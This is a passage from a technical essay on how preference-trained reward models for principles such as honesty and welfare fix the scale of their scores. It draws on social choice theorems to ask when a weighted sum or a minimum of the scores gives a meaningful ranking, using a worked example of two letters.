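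Preference labels determine only the gap between two responses' rewards divided by the temperature $T$. Standard training sets $T=1$ for every reward model, so a principle with noisier labels gets smaller gaps throughout. If annotators for one principle pick the better response 90% of the time, the learned gap is 2.20 logits. If annotators for another principle face the same underlying gap but pick the better response only 73% of the time, the learned gap is 0.99 logits.

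This can decide the example of the letter, where doubling the honesty scores alone makes the sum favor B. If the honesty annotators had received clearer instructions and chosen with half the noise, their gaps would have doubled in just this way, though nobody had changed their mind about either letter. (Whether a logit of honesty should count for as much as a logit of welfare is a separate, ethical question.)

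The same ambiguity arises in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which infers how much weight a person gives to each of several rewards. Multiplying all the weights and the temperature by the same number does not change any predicted choice. The paper requires the weights to sum to one, which also fixes the temperature if the choices vary enough. This works because only the relative weights matter there. The requirement is a convention about units, and another convention would fit the choices equally well.

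The noise can also vary within one reward model. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own noise scale, since an unclear request makes judgements less certain. Binary choices then identify only the gap divided by that prompt's noise, so a gap of 1 logit may represent a different underlying difference on a clear prompt than on an unclear one. They estimate the noise scale from features of the prompt and from how strongly annotators said they preferred a response. They don't claim to recover the true noise, because their estimate may also pick up the difficulty of the task or errors in the auxiliary models.

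### Is the noise logistic?

The logistic curve is itself an assumption. A common alternative, the probit model, uses the cumulative normal curve. The two convert the same label frequencies into different gaps:

| Share preferring the better response | Logistic gap | Probit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |

The logistic and probit curves imply different proportions between reward gaps. The gap at a 99% preference rate is 4.6 times the gap at 73% under the logistic curve and 3.8 times under the probit. An interval scale should preserve these ratios of differences. A change of unit alone would not matter much, because it would leave them the same.

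Kallus (2025) shows in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that we can recover these ratios without knowing the curve, which statisticians call the link function. Gaps must add up, so A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. If the comparisons cover enough triples of responses, with gaps of every size, only a rescaling of the true gaps adds up for all of them. The data then determine the scores except for one positive multiplier and an offset for each prompt.

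However, the differences that would reveal the right curve are small. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the logistic curve predicts that 88% will prefer A to C, and the probit predicts 89%. Telling the two curves apart using only comparisons of A and C would take roughly 4,000 labels. Kallus's result also requires the same curve on every prompt, so it doesn't solve the problem of noise that varies by prompt.

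There may also be no scores that fit the preferences. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tests for this by adding up the log-odds of the preferences around a cycle, from A to B to C and back to A. Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the preferences exactly only if every such sum is zero. If 73% prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, the sum is $0.99+0.99-0.99=0.99$, so no three scores can reproduce these preferences exactly.

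Passing the test proves little. The same paper considers annotators who pay only partial attention and otherwise rely on defaults, such as preferring concise answers or familiar formats. Labels based on such defaults can fit Bradley-Terry scores perfectly and still reverse the ranking that the annotators would give on reflection. In that case, even the order of the scores reflects only the labels and may not match anyone's considered judgements.

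Preference training returns scores even when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the data. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that training then targets the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones, measured by KL divergence on the pairs in the dataset. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the networks approached the same target scores whether or not the data fitted the model. But the average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points with data that fitted and 6.6 with data that didn't, a difference that couldn't be detected from the scores alone. Pukdee and colleagues add that the model is suspect when annotators or developers create the preferred response by editing the rejected one, since the two are then far from independent.

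In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study the broader problem of inferring goals from behavior. They assume that every simple model of human choice is wrong to some degree, and ask whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly or badly wrong rewards. For reward models, the answer depends on which feature of the scores a developer uses, because an error in the choice model's curve can distort the gaps between scores without changing their order.

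### One label per pair

The formula for the gap assumes many judgements of the same pair, but real datasets usually have only one. A single judgement is always unanimous, so $p=1$ and the log-odds are infinite. The loss for a correctly ordered pair is 0.127 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4, and it keeps falling as the gap grows without ever reaching zero. A network that orders every training pair correctly can therefore always lower its loss by multiplying all its scores by a number above one.

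The score gaps grow until something else stops them, such as a penalty on large weights or the end of training. The score's unit then reflects the developer's settings more than the annotators' consistency. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove that solutions for graded labels are likewise unbounded without regularization if some setting of the network grades every training example correctly.

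*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) concludes that one label per pair makes it impossible to recover how often people would choose each response. This is true of a pair considered alone, but a network pools information from similar pairs. If three quarters of the labels on similar pairs favor the warmer letter, a network too constrained to memorize each label will learn a reward gap of about 1.1 logits. The estimate depends on which pairs the network treats as similar, which the labels don't determine.

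Pooling matters most for ratios of gaps, which need at least three responses to the same prompt. When each prompt has only one labeled pair, no annotator has compared the third response with the other two.

Pukdee and colleagues identify two limits on the error with finite data: the size of the true gaps and how well the training comparisons connect the responses to be scored. They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The average margins ranged from 8.8 to 11.3, and the models ordered between 74% and 82% of the test pairs correctly. If those margins are raw Bradley-Terry gaps, even the smallest average corresponds to a predicted preference of more than 99.9%. Some of the mismatch between that prediction and the accuracy may come from the test labels, which a different reward model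 supplied, but the margins are still hard to interpret as the log-odds of anyone's preference.

### Do the gaps measure how much better a response is?

These results support two readings of a reward score. On the first, the developer trusts the noise model, with its logistic curve and its fixed temperature. The admissible transformations of model $i$ are then

$$r_i(x,y)\;\mapsto\; r_i(x,y)+C_i(x),$$

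so differences are meaningful in a fixed unit, the logit, and only the zero is free. On the second, the developer doesn't trust the noise model, and any strictly increasing transformation is admissible for each prompt. Only the order remains. A developer who trusts the curve but not the temperature is in between, with a separate interval scale for each model. Arrow's theorem covers that case as well as the purely ordinal one.

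*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a learned reward only needs to rank responses as the true reward would. A correct ranking is enough for best-of-$n$ selection with a single reward model. But the paper's condition also covers the order of responses to different prompts. Comparisons within prompts can't establish that order, because adding a different constant to each prompt's scores can reverse it without changing any of those comparisons.

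Whitfill and Slocum argue against reading the gaps between reward scores as amounts of value. In one of their examples, two responses differ only by an obvious spelling error. In another, one response gives sound medical advice and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both cases, so Bradley-Terry assigns the two improvements the same importance. Wang and colleagues make a related point about very good responses. Moving from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating a reference response adds 2.3 logits, about as much as moving from 50% to 91%, but a person might barely notice the first improvement.

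The disagreement is about why annotators err. Error rates measure how close two responses are in value if that closeness causes the errors, but annotators may also err because the better response is hard to spot. Both surely happen, and the second is a serious problem for ethical principles. An obvious white lie would get near-unanimous labels from honesty annotators, and therefore a large reward gap, however little the lie mattered. A response's effects on someone's welfare are often important but hard to predict, which leads to noisy labels and small gaps.

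The difference between two reward scores can therefore be read as a logit that predicts how often annotators will prefer one response to the other, if the network's predictions are accurate on new labels. Reading that difference as the strength of a moral reason also requires assuming that annotators make fewer errors when the reason is more important.

### Asking annotators for more than a choice

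Whitfill and Slocum propose to collect the missing information directly. They asked five annotators how much of a fixed budget, shared across all prompts, they would pay to replace one response with the other in more than 25,000 pairs. Annotators reported that this took 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing between the responses. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on binary preferences. Some advantage was to be expected because only the first model was trained on amounts.

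Whitfill and Slocum also report that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, which they count as evidence against Bradley-Terry. This evidence is weaker, because the model implies logistic noise in judgements of a single pair, and amounts pooled over many pairs with different gaps need not be logistic even if the model is true. The payments were also hypothetical, and the method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator. It is less clear what a price for honesty would mean to someone who thinks lying is wrong at any price.

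Response times are easier to collect, and they also carry information about the size of a gap. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses them because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Since some annotators are quicker than others, the method compares times only within a group, such as the choices of one annotator. Within that group, a choice made in 1.2 seconds should have a larger gap than one made in 2.3 seconds. Ranking the comparisons by time orders the gaps, which under reasonable assumptions determines the scores up to a change of zero and unit. In simulations with known utilities, ResponseRank matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61 to 83% of the data. The difficulty about visibility remains, since people also choose quickly when an error is easy to spot.

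Many datasets already include grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Developers have often turned these into numbers by hand. Meta's Llama 2 team, for example, tried requiring extra gaps between scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades. Afsharrad and colleagues cite this example and object that nothing in the data justifies such values. Their alternative learns thresholds along with the scores, so that "slightly better" covers gaps between one threshold and the next. It predicted about 85% of held-out grades to within one level. The thresholds are in logits, so this method also relies on the assumption about noise. Without that assumption, the grades still roughly rank the gaps by size.

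Khorasani and colleagues show when margins set by hand can fix the unit of a reward score. Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 fit all three margins and leave the noise scale undetermined. If the margin for A over C is 1 instead, no three numbers fit, and the mismatch determines the noise scale. But the unit then comes from the developer's decision to call a grade "1", and a single comparison per prompt is never enough to fix it.

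All of these signals are relative, so scores trained on them lack what *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) calls a trusted threshold for acceptable quality. The paper's reward model outputs a probability for each of a finite set of ratings. Labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" tie ranges of these ratings to absolute judgements, but the ratings are still ordinal.

Yes-or-no labels are the simplest absolute signal. Wang and colleagues note that if annotators mark each response as good or not, ordinary training makes the score the log-odds that the response is good. Adding a constant would change the predictions, so there is no prompt offset. A score of zero means that half of the annotators would say yes. The score still measures only how many annotators approve, not how strongly, so a response that everyone finds barely acceptable scores higher than one that most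 people love and a few reject.

Automatic tests don't need annotators. Skalse and colleagues show that observing the exact total reward of every trajectory fixes those totals completely. A count of broken rules or passed software tests is fixed in the same way, as long as the count itself is what matters. If the count only stands in for quality, the tenth passed test may be worth much less than the first.

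The table gives the scale that each signal supports within a single reward model, assuming plenty of data.

| Training signal | Main assumption | Scale if it holds | Scale if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless rankings | Annotators rank responses without error | Ordinal | Ordinal at best |
| Noisy pairs | Errors follow the logistic curve, with equal noise on every prompt | Interval with a fixed unit, the logit, and a free zero for each prompt | Ordinal |
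| Lotteries | Choices follow expected value | Interval | Ordinal |
| Yes-or-no labels | Annotators apply one standard, with logistic noise | Absolute, in logits above or below the standard | Ordinal, plus which responses most annotators approve |
| Graded ratings | Logistic noise, with fixed thresholds between grades | Interval with a fixed unit, the logit, and a free zero for each prompt | Ordinal, plus a rough order of gaps |
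| Checkable tests | The count itself is what matters | Absolute | Ordinal, if a higher count still means a better response |

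## When is the sum of reward scores meaningful?

A weighted sum ranks two responses to a prompt using only the gap between their scores under each reward model, and preference labels can determine these gaps. But the labels don't show whether a one-point gap on honesty should count as much as a one-point gap on welfare, and the ranking depends on this.

### Which changes of scale the sum survives

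Write $d_i=r_i(A)-r_i(B)$ for A's lead over B under reward model $i$. The sum ranks A above B when $\sum_i w_i d_i$ is positive. Now replace every score $r_i$ by $a\,r_i+b_i$, with one positive multiplier $a$ for all models and a separate offset $b_i$ for each. A's total lead becomes

$$\sum_i w_i\big[(a\,r_i(A)+b_i)-(a\,r_i(B)+b_i)\big]=a\sum_i w_i d_i.$$

The sum ranks responses the same way if we multiply every model's scores by the same positive number and add a constant to each model's scores, even if the constant differs between models. The constants cancel when we subtract one response's sum from another's, and the positive multiplier can't change the sign of the difference. Unit comparability allows exactly these transformations.

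If each model has its own multiplier $a_i$, the total lead is $\sum_i w_i a_i d_i$. The lead is still positive when every model scores A higher. But if one model with a positive weight scores B higher, a large enough multiplier on that model puts B ahead. In the letter example, with both weights at 1, A's total lead is $a_{\text{welfare}}-0.8\,a_{\text{honesty}}$, so A wins only if the honesty multiplier is less than 1.25 times the welfare multiplier.

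| Change to the scores | Total for A | Total for B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5.8 | A |
| Add 10 to honesty | 16 | 15.8 | A |
| Triple honesty | 10 | 11.4 | B |
| Take the natural logarithm of every score | 2.08 | 2.13 | B |

The last row applies the same increasing function to both models' scores, which preserves every comparison of levels. A's honesty score is still the lowest of the four and its welfare score is still the highest, but B now has the higher total. Level comparability alone is therefore not enough to make the sum meaningful, whereas unit comparability is enough even when levels can't be compared.

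Prompt offsets also cancel, so they don't change the ranking. But the units have to match on each prompt separately. If an unclear request doubles the noise in the honesty labels but not in the welfare labels, honesty's influence on that prompt halves. If it doubles the noise in both, the ranking doesn't change.

A developer might prefer to add the logarithms of the scores, or some other increasing function $g$ of them. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, show that differences in $g(r_i)$, rather than in $r_i$, must then be comparable between models. They find this assumption hard to justify unless $g$ is a straight line, in which case the rule is equivalent to the ordinary sum.

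### Why only weighted sums remain

The proof above shows that unit comparability is enough for a weighted sum. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) proves that a rule must be the unweighted sum if it meets five conditions. The rule gives a ranking for every possible profile, satisfies independence, and respects unit comparability. It also ranks one response above another whenever no model scores it lower and at least one scores it higher (strong Pareto), and its ranking stays the same when the models' names are swapped (anonymity).

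Roberts states the version without anonymity, which is the relevant one when credences are unequal. It allows only weighted sums in which no weight is negative and at least two are positive. If two responses have equal weighted totals, other considerations can break the tie.

d'Aspremont and Gevers adapted their theorem from work by the mathematician John Milnor on decisions under uncertainty, where the numbers are an act's payoffs in different possible states of the world. Moral hedging arguably resembles Milnor's problem more than it resembles welfare economics, with the principles that might be right in place of the possible states.

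Only weighted sums survive because the rule has to trade one principle against another at a fixed rate. Since offsets are arbitrary, we can shift the scores so that B has (0, 0) and A has (1, −0.8). The rule's choice between A and B can therefore depend only on the differences between their scores. Suppose the rule prefers A. It must then prefer a response with scores (2, −1.6) to A, because that response differs from A exactly as A differs from B, and it must therefore prefer that response to B too. So if it is worth giving up 0.8 points of honesty for 1 point of welfare, it is worth giving up 1.6 for 2 and, by the same reasoning, 0.4 for 0.5. The same rate applies wherever the scores start.

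This is a substantial moral commitment. Someone might think that a small loss of honesty matters little in a very honest response and a great deal in one that is already misleading. A rule that respects unit comparability can't reflect that view, because "already misleading" refers to a level of honesty. Critics of utilitarianism, including Rawls and Sen, have long objected that a sum ignores how welfare is distributed. d'Aspremont and Gevers observe that the invariance condition itself imposes this indifference, so a developer who shares the objection needs more or different information about the scores.

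Blackorby and colleagues strengthened the theorem in a way that fits reward models closely. They allow only separate offsets, with each model's unit fixed. That is the scale preference training provides if the developer trusts the noise model. Even then, anonymity and weak Pareto leave only the plain sum. Their argument is short enough to apply to the letter:

1. Raise both of B's scores by 0.1, from (3, 2.8) to (3.1, 2.9). By weak Pareto, this improved version beats B, and it has the same total as A, which is 6.
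2. Subtract 3.1 from the welfare scores and 2 from the honesty scores. A now has (0.9, 0) and the improved version has (0, 0.9).
3. By anonymity, these two are equally good. A therefore ties with the improved version of B, and so beats B itself.

The third step equates 0.9 points of welfare with 0.9 points of honesty. Anonymity is an attractive demand for impartiality between people, since nobody should count for more because of who they are. Applied to reward models, it amounts to assuming that a point of each principle is worth the same, which the proof can't justify.

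### When the gaps can only be ranked

An annotator may find it easier to say which of two gaps is larger than to say by how much. They might judge that response A's advantage in welfare outweighs response B's advantage in honesty without being able to put a number on either. Roberts asked what follows from such a ranking of gaps when it covers only the two responses being compared.

Suppose we add a third reward model, for privacy. A leads by 1 point on welfare, and B leads by 0.8 on honesty and 0.4 on privacy, so the equal-weight sum favors B by 1.2 to 1. If B's privacy lead were only 0.1, the sum would favor A by 1 to 0.9, even though the three gaps would still rank in the same order, so that order alone doesn't determine whether the sum favors A or B.

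Unequal weights cause the same trouble with only two models. If honesty counts double, B's honesty lead of 0.8 becomes 1.6, which exceeds A's lead of 1, so B wins. If B's honesty lead were 0.4, it would become 0.8 and A would win. The winner changes, although A's unweighted lead is larger in both cases. Roberts proves that, under conditions like Arrow's, the only rules that work with this information are sums that give two models equal weight and ignore all the others.

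Other responses can make the general weighted sum meaningful again. Response C, the blunt letter, scores 3.2 on honesty, 0.4 more than B. That gap equals B's privacy lead over A, so B's honesty and privacy leads over A add up to C's honesty lead over A, which is 1.2. This is larger than A's welfare lead over B, so B has the higher sum. We can reach this result without stating any numbers, if we know that the first two gaps are equal and that C's honesty lead over A is larger than A's welfare lead over B. With enough responses of this kind, one can lay equal steps end to end and count them, which makes any set of weights usable.

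C affects the choice between A and B here only by helping to measure the gaps. Roberts points out that the standard theory relies on this use of other options. Under its independence condition, the verdict on two options can depend only on their own utilities, but those utilities were constructed using information about other options. He thinks few people have noticed this dependence.

If a developer has two equally weighted principles, it could be enough to ask annotators which gap is larger for each pair of responses. With credences of 70% and 30%, or with a dozen principles, they would have to compare gaps across many responses.

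### A credence is not yet a weight

The theorem doesn't specify the weights, but the obvious choice for a developer who is hedging between principles is to weight each one by their credence in it. With 70% credence in the welfare principle and 30% in the honesty principle, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. A's welfare lead then contributes $0.7\times1=0.7$ and B's honesty lead contributes $0.3\times0.8=0.24$, so A wins easily.

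But this calculation assumes that a point is worth the same under both principles. Suppose a point of honesty represents three times as much moral value as a point of welfare. B's lead now contributes $0.3\times3\times0.8=0.72$, and B wins. The credences are still 70% and 30%. In general, the weight on model $i$ should be

$$w_i=p_i\,k_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the credence in the principle and $k_i$ is the value of one point of its score in some common unit. A credence says how likely a principle is to be right, and $k_i$ says how much is at stake, if it is right, in a one-point difference. Until someone fixes the ratio of the $k_i$, 70% credence in a principle settles nothing about a case where the principles disagree.

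Developers can avoid choosing $k_i$ explicitly by adjusting the weights until the policy behaves well. Suppose this leads to weights of 0.7 on welfare and 0.3 on honesty. They look like credences, but many combinations of credence and unit would produce them:

| Credence in welfare | Credence in honesty | Value of an honesty point, in welfare points | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 1 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
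| 50% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.18 | 0.7 and 0.3 |

The weights in the table are scaled to add up to one, which is allowed because multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking. For the same reason, people's overall preferences can determine only the relative sizes of weights learned from them.

The difference between tuned weights and credences matters when either the credences or the sizes of the reward gaps change. If a new argument reduces the developer's credence in welfare from 70% to 50%, the ratio of the honesty weight to the welfare weight should rise by a factor of 7/3, whatever the units. If clearer instructions to annotators double all the honesty gaps, the honesty weight should halve, regardless of the developer's credences. A developer who mistakes tuned weights for credences would see no reason to adjust them in the second case,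 and honesty's influence would double by accident.

### Is a logit the same size in every reward model?

One old proposal would set the units by measurement. Psychologists define a just-noticeable difference (jnd) as the smallest change a person detects with a given probability, typically 75%. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested using these steps to add up happiness across people: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) defends a modern version.

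Bradley-Terry scores seem to suit this proposal. If one just-noticeable difference (jnd) is the gap at which the better response is preferred 75% of the time, it equals $\ln 3\approx1.10$ logits in every reward model, so adding logits is equivalent to adding jnds. A's welfare lead is about 0.91 jnds and B's honesty lead about 0.73. Raising the threshold to 90% would make a jnd 2.20 logits in both models, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect the relative weight of their scores.

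Argenziano and Gilboa begin their case for the unit with examples. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres between the parking spot and the door, while a healthy driver may not. This fits the common view that the disabled driver should get the nearer spot. A poor person notices a dollar that a rich person wouldn't. The argument doesn't require comparing levels, so nobody has to decide whether one person's misery is as deep as another's.

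Their formal result rests on an axiom they call Consistency. If only one person's situation changes, society prefers the change exactly when that person does, and a difference too small for that person to notice is also too small for society. From this they derive a sum that weights each person's utility in inverse proportion to that person's jnd. The formula is guaranteed only for options that lie whole numbers of jnds apart. Society also has its own threshold in this model. If one extends the formula to A and B and gives the combined score a threshold of 1.10 logits too, A's total lead of 0.2 is far too small to count as a preference.

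Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that measuring gaps in jnds doesn't determine how to weigh them. Someone can agree that one person gains two jnds from a change and another loses one, and still think the second person should count for more. The equal weighting of jnds comes from the axiom, which is much less convincing for moral principles than for people.

A hardship that someone can't detect is hardly a hardship, at least while it stays undetectable. But a reward model depends on what annotators notice, and they usually aren't the people affected. Consistency would give no weight to a lie that honesty annotators can't detect, even though it is still a lie.

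Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a case that makes this worse, in which a connoisseur and a novice are to share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. The connoisseur perceives many just-noticeable differences between the bottles and the novice perceives few, so counting these differences gives the connoisseur the better bottle. That seems unfair, especially if the connoisseur acquired the taste by being rich. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that taste can develop, so a society that looks further ahead would give the novice some good wine now so that two people can appreciate it later.

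The reply doesn't carry over to reward models. Suppose professional fact-checkers label honesty while untrained annotators label welfare. The fact-checkers make fewer errors, so the gaps between honesty scores are larger and honesty gets more weight in the sum. Training the welfare annotators would then give welfare more weight, even though it wouldn't make people's welfare more important.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* models the log-odds of a label as $\beta$ times the true difference in reward, plus a term for the annotator's habits. Here $\beta$ measures how closely the annotator attends to the relevant difference. If habits play no role and $\beta$ is the same for every pair, ordinary training recovers the true reward multiplied by $\beta$. This scaling is harmless within one reward model, but in a sum each model's $\beta$ acts as an extra weight that nobody chose. If $\beta$ were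 three times as large for the welfare annotators as for the honesty annotators, correcting for it would triple the honesty gaps relative to the welfare gaps, and B would win by 11.4 to 10. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* also proves that comparison labels alone can't separate attention from reward, so collecting more of them wouldn't reveal the correction.

Label frequencies can also reflect disagreement among annotators. Suppose all of them see the difference between A and B clearly, but 73% hold a view of welfare that favors A and 27% hold one that favors B. The fitted gap is again 1 logit, but it now measures how divided the annotators are. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible network, Bradley-Terry training on such labels ranks responses by how often annotators prefer each one to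 an alternative drawn at random from the comparison set. This is a form of the Borda count, which rewards broad acceptability over strong support.

Halpern and colleagues add that near-copies of one response in the comparison set can change the scores of the other responses. They also report that many developers replace the individual votes on a pair with the majority's choice before training. A 55% majority and a 99% majority then produce the same label, so the vote frequencies needed to derive a jnd are lost.

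The jnd proposal is still better than adding raw network outputs with no interpretation. If the same people label both principles under the same conditions, differences in skill and care may partly cancel out. But breaches of some principles would still be easier to spot than breaches of others.

### Choosing a common unit

In 1957 the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that two people's utilities seem to lack an "outside thing" against which to measure both. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, turn this remark into a definition. Utilities are comparable, in their sense, if some operation on the options raises everyone's utility by the same amount. Formally, there must be a family of changes $\varphi_t$ such that

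$$u_i(\varphi_t(x))=u_i(x)+t$$

for every person $i$, every option $x$ and every feasible amount $t$. Making the change by $t_1$ and then by $t_2$ must have the same effect as making it by $t_1+t_2$. If each person's utility is the amount of some good plus a term for everything else, then adding $t$ units of that good is such an operation. It doesn't have to involve a physical good, though. For reward models, it could be an edit that raises a response's welfare and honesty scores by the same number of points, whatever the response was like before.

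Caradonna and Raines prove that, under this definition, the only transformations guaranteed to preserve comparability are a common multiplier with separate offsets. They also prove that a planner who relies only on comparisons of this kind, and satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, must add the utilities. This improves on earlier theorems, which assumed unit comparability from the start, by giving a test for when it is at least coherent to treat scores as having a common unit. The test is not meant to show how much happiness anyone feels.

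For two conflicting principles, however, the test is too easy to pass. Suppose an edit adds 1 point to welfare and 1 to honesty. If the honesty scores are tripled, that edit no longer raises both scores equally, but an edit that originally added 1 point to welfare and a third of a point to honesty now does. If responses can vary enough for both edits to exist, both sets of scores are comparable, each in its own unit. Yet the original scores put A ahead, and the tripled scores put B ahead. Choosing which edit counts as "one unit" is therefore the same decision as choosing the exchange rate between honesty and welfare.

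Caradonna and Raines say that when several common units exist, the choice among them has to rest on economic or ethical considerations. They show that three well-known ways of combining people's preferences over gambles all sum comparable utilities, but in different units. The first adds weighted expected utilities, the second gives everyone's utilities the same range before adding them, and the third adds the logarithms of utilities measured from the worst outcome.

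One of their examples uses log-odds. Everyone in it cares about the log-odds of getting a good prize instead of a bad one, plus some function of the chances within each group of prizes. Shifting probability from the bad prizes to the good ones raises everyone's utility equally, so log-odds are a common unit. The people in the example agree on which prizes are good, so their log-odds refer to the same event. The example doesn't support adding the logits of a welfare model and an honesty model, because those refer to different events (welfare annotators preferring a response and honesty annotators preferring it).

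The definition is more demanding when two models rank everything the same way. Suppose one honesty model's scores are always three times another's. No edit can raise both by the same amount, so the two fail the test until rescaling makes their score gaps equal. The test can therefore fix the relative unit of two models that never disagree, even though any positive weights would give the same ranking.

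## When is the lowest reward score meaningful?

Finding a response's lowest score requires comparing scores from different reward models directly, which adding them never requires. It doesn't require knowing the sizes of the gaps between scores.

### Which changes of scale the minimum survives

Apply one strictly increasing function $\varphi$ to every model's scores. The function keeps all the numbers in order, so the lowest score stays the lowest:

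$$\min_i \varphi(r_i)=\varphi\big(\min_i r_i\big).$$

If B's lowest score is above A's, it is still above A's after the change. The minimum therefore gives the same ranking under every transformation that level comparability allows. Changing only one model's scores can reverse that ranking, as the letter example shows.

| Change to the scores | A's lowest score | B's lowest score | Higher minimum |
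|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.8 | B |
| Take the natural logarithm of every score | 0.69 | 1.03 | B |
| Square every score | 4 | 7.84 | B |
| Triple honesty | 4 | 3 | A |
| Add 10 to honesty | 4 | 3 | A |

Taking logarithms, which reversed the sum's ranking, doesn't change the minimum's. Adding 10 to the honesty scores reverses the minimum's ranking and leaves the sum's unchanged. The minimum's ranking depends only on the order of the four scores, $2<2.8<3<4$, so the differences between them don't have to be meaningful. But the order has to include comparisons between the two models' scores, such as "A's honesty score is lower than B's welfare score", which neither model can supply.

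### From comparable levels to the worst-off principle

If only the levels of scores are comparable across reward models, few rules remain. Roberts reports that under conditions like Arrow's, the combined score must be the score of a single reward model. The rule can pick that model by its name, by its position in the order of scores, or by both. If the rule must also be anonymous, it can't use names, so it must pick a fixed position such as the lowest, the middle or the highest. Roberts credits this step to Gevers. Hammond and Strasnick showed that only the lowest position remains under a minimal equity condition, which requires lower scores to count for at least as much as higher ones.

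With two reward models, anonymity, independence and strong Pareto together let us list each response's scores in increasing order without recording which model gave them. A has (2, 4) and B has (2.8, 3). If one response were higher in both places, it would win by strong Pareto. Otherwise one response's scores lie inside the other's, as B's lie inside A's. Leaving tied scores aside, applying the same increasing transformation to all the scores can turn any such case into any other, so the verdict must be the same in all of them. The two responses can't always tie, because raising B's scores to 2.9 and 3.1 makes B better while keeping its scores inside A's. So either the inner response always wins, which gives the minimum, or the outer one always wins, which gives the maximum. Minimal equity excludes the maximum, which leaves the minimum.

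The same argument shows how extreme the rule is. If A's welfare score rose from 4 to 400, the order of the four scores wouldn't change, so B would still win. Giving up 397 points of welfare for 0.8 points of honesty seems absurd. But anyone who finds it absurd is comparing a difference in one model's scores with a difference in another's, and so believes that the scores carry more information than levels. d'Aspremont and Gevers call it "extremist" to prefer the worse-off party in every such conflict. They add that this is fully apparent when the worst-off person is in conflict with everyone else. Eleven reward models could all score A higher by any amount, and B would still win if its lowest score were higher than A's.

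With three or more models, a rule could also use the middle score. d'Aspremont and Gevers exclude this by requiring separability, meaning that a model that gives both responses the same score shouldn't affect the choice between them. Suppose two models give A scores of 2 and 4, and B scores of 2.8 and 3. If a privacy model gives both responses 5, the middle scores are 4 for A and 3 for B, so A wins. If it gives both 1, the middle scores are 2 for A and 2.8 for B, so B wins.

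The plain minimum violates separability too. If both responses have a privacy score of 1, both minima are 1 and the responses tie. The lexical version, leximin, breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. Here B wins, 2.8 to 2. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that leximin and its mirror image, which starts from the highest score, are the only rules that satisfy independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and invariance under common increasing transformations.

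No function that returns a single number can reproduce the leximin ranking for all possible scores, so leximin can't serve directly as a reward for reinforcement learning, though it does work for best-of-$n$ selection. Leximin differs from the minimum only when the lowest scores tie exactly, which is rare between network outputs unless the developer rounds or caps them.

d'Aspremont and Gevers also consider whether someone might choose leximin to save on information, since an order of levels seems less demanding than comparable differences. They doubt that the saving is real once one allows comparisons between people at all. For reward models, the cost runs the other way. Preference training estimates differences within each model, which are at least a starting point for the sum, and provides no levels.

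### Credences do not fit into a minimum

A person who is 99% sure of a welfare principle and 1% sure of an honesty principle gets the same minimum as someone who is evenly divided between them. Under Roberts's result, credences can't act as weights even without anonymity. They can affect only which model's score counts, as they would if a developer left out every principle below 10% credence.

Multiplying each score by its credence before taking the minimum can make a reward model matter less as credence in it rises. With 70% credence in welfare and 30% in honesty, A scores 2.8 on welfare and 0.6 on honesty, while B scores 2.1 and 0.84, so B wins. With 30% in welfare and 70% in honesty, A scores 1.2 and 1.4, while B scores 0.9 and 1.96. A now wins, although it is the less honest letter and the developer has become more confident in honesty. The new weights raise each letter's honesty score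 above its welfare score, so welfare determines both minimums.

*MPO* (2025), a paper on training with diverse preferences, describes the minimum as the lowest weighted sum that any choice of weights can give. For response A, that choice puts all the weight on honesty. A developer who uses the minimum therefore judges each response by the credences that are worst for it, which can differ between two responses to the same prompt. This is cautious, but it has little to do with how likely each principle is to be right.

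### A prompt offset can decide the winner

The prompt offset, which preference labels leave undetermined, cancels in a sum. In a minimum, it can decide which principle counts as worst served.

| Constant added to honesty on this prompt | Model with A's lowest score | Model with B's lowest score | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Honesty | Honesty | B |
| Between 0.2 and 1 | Honesty | Welfare | B |
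| Between 1 and 2 | Honesty | Welfare | A |
| Above 2 | Welfare | Welfare | A |

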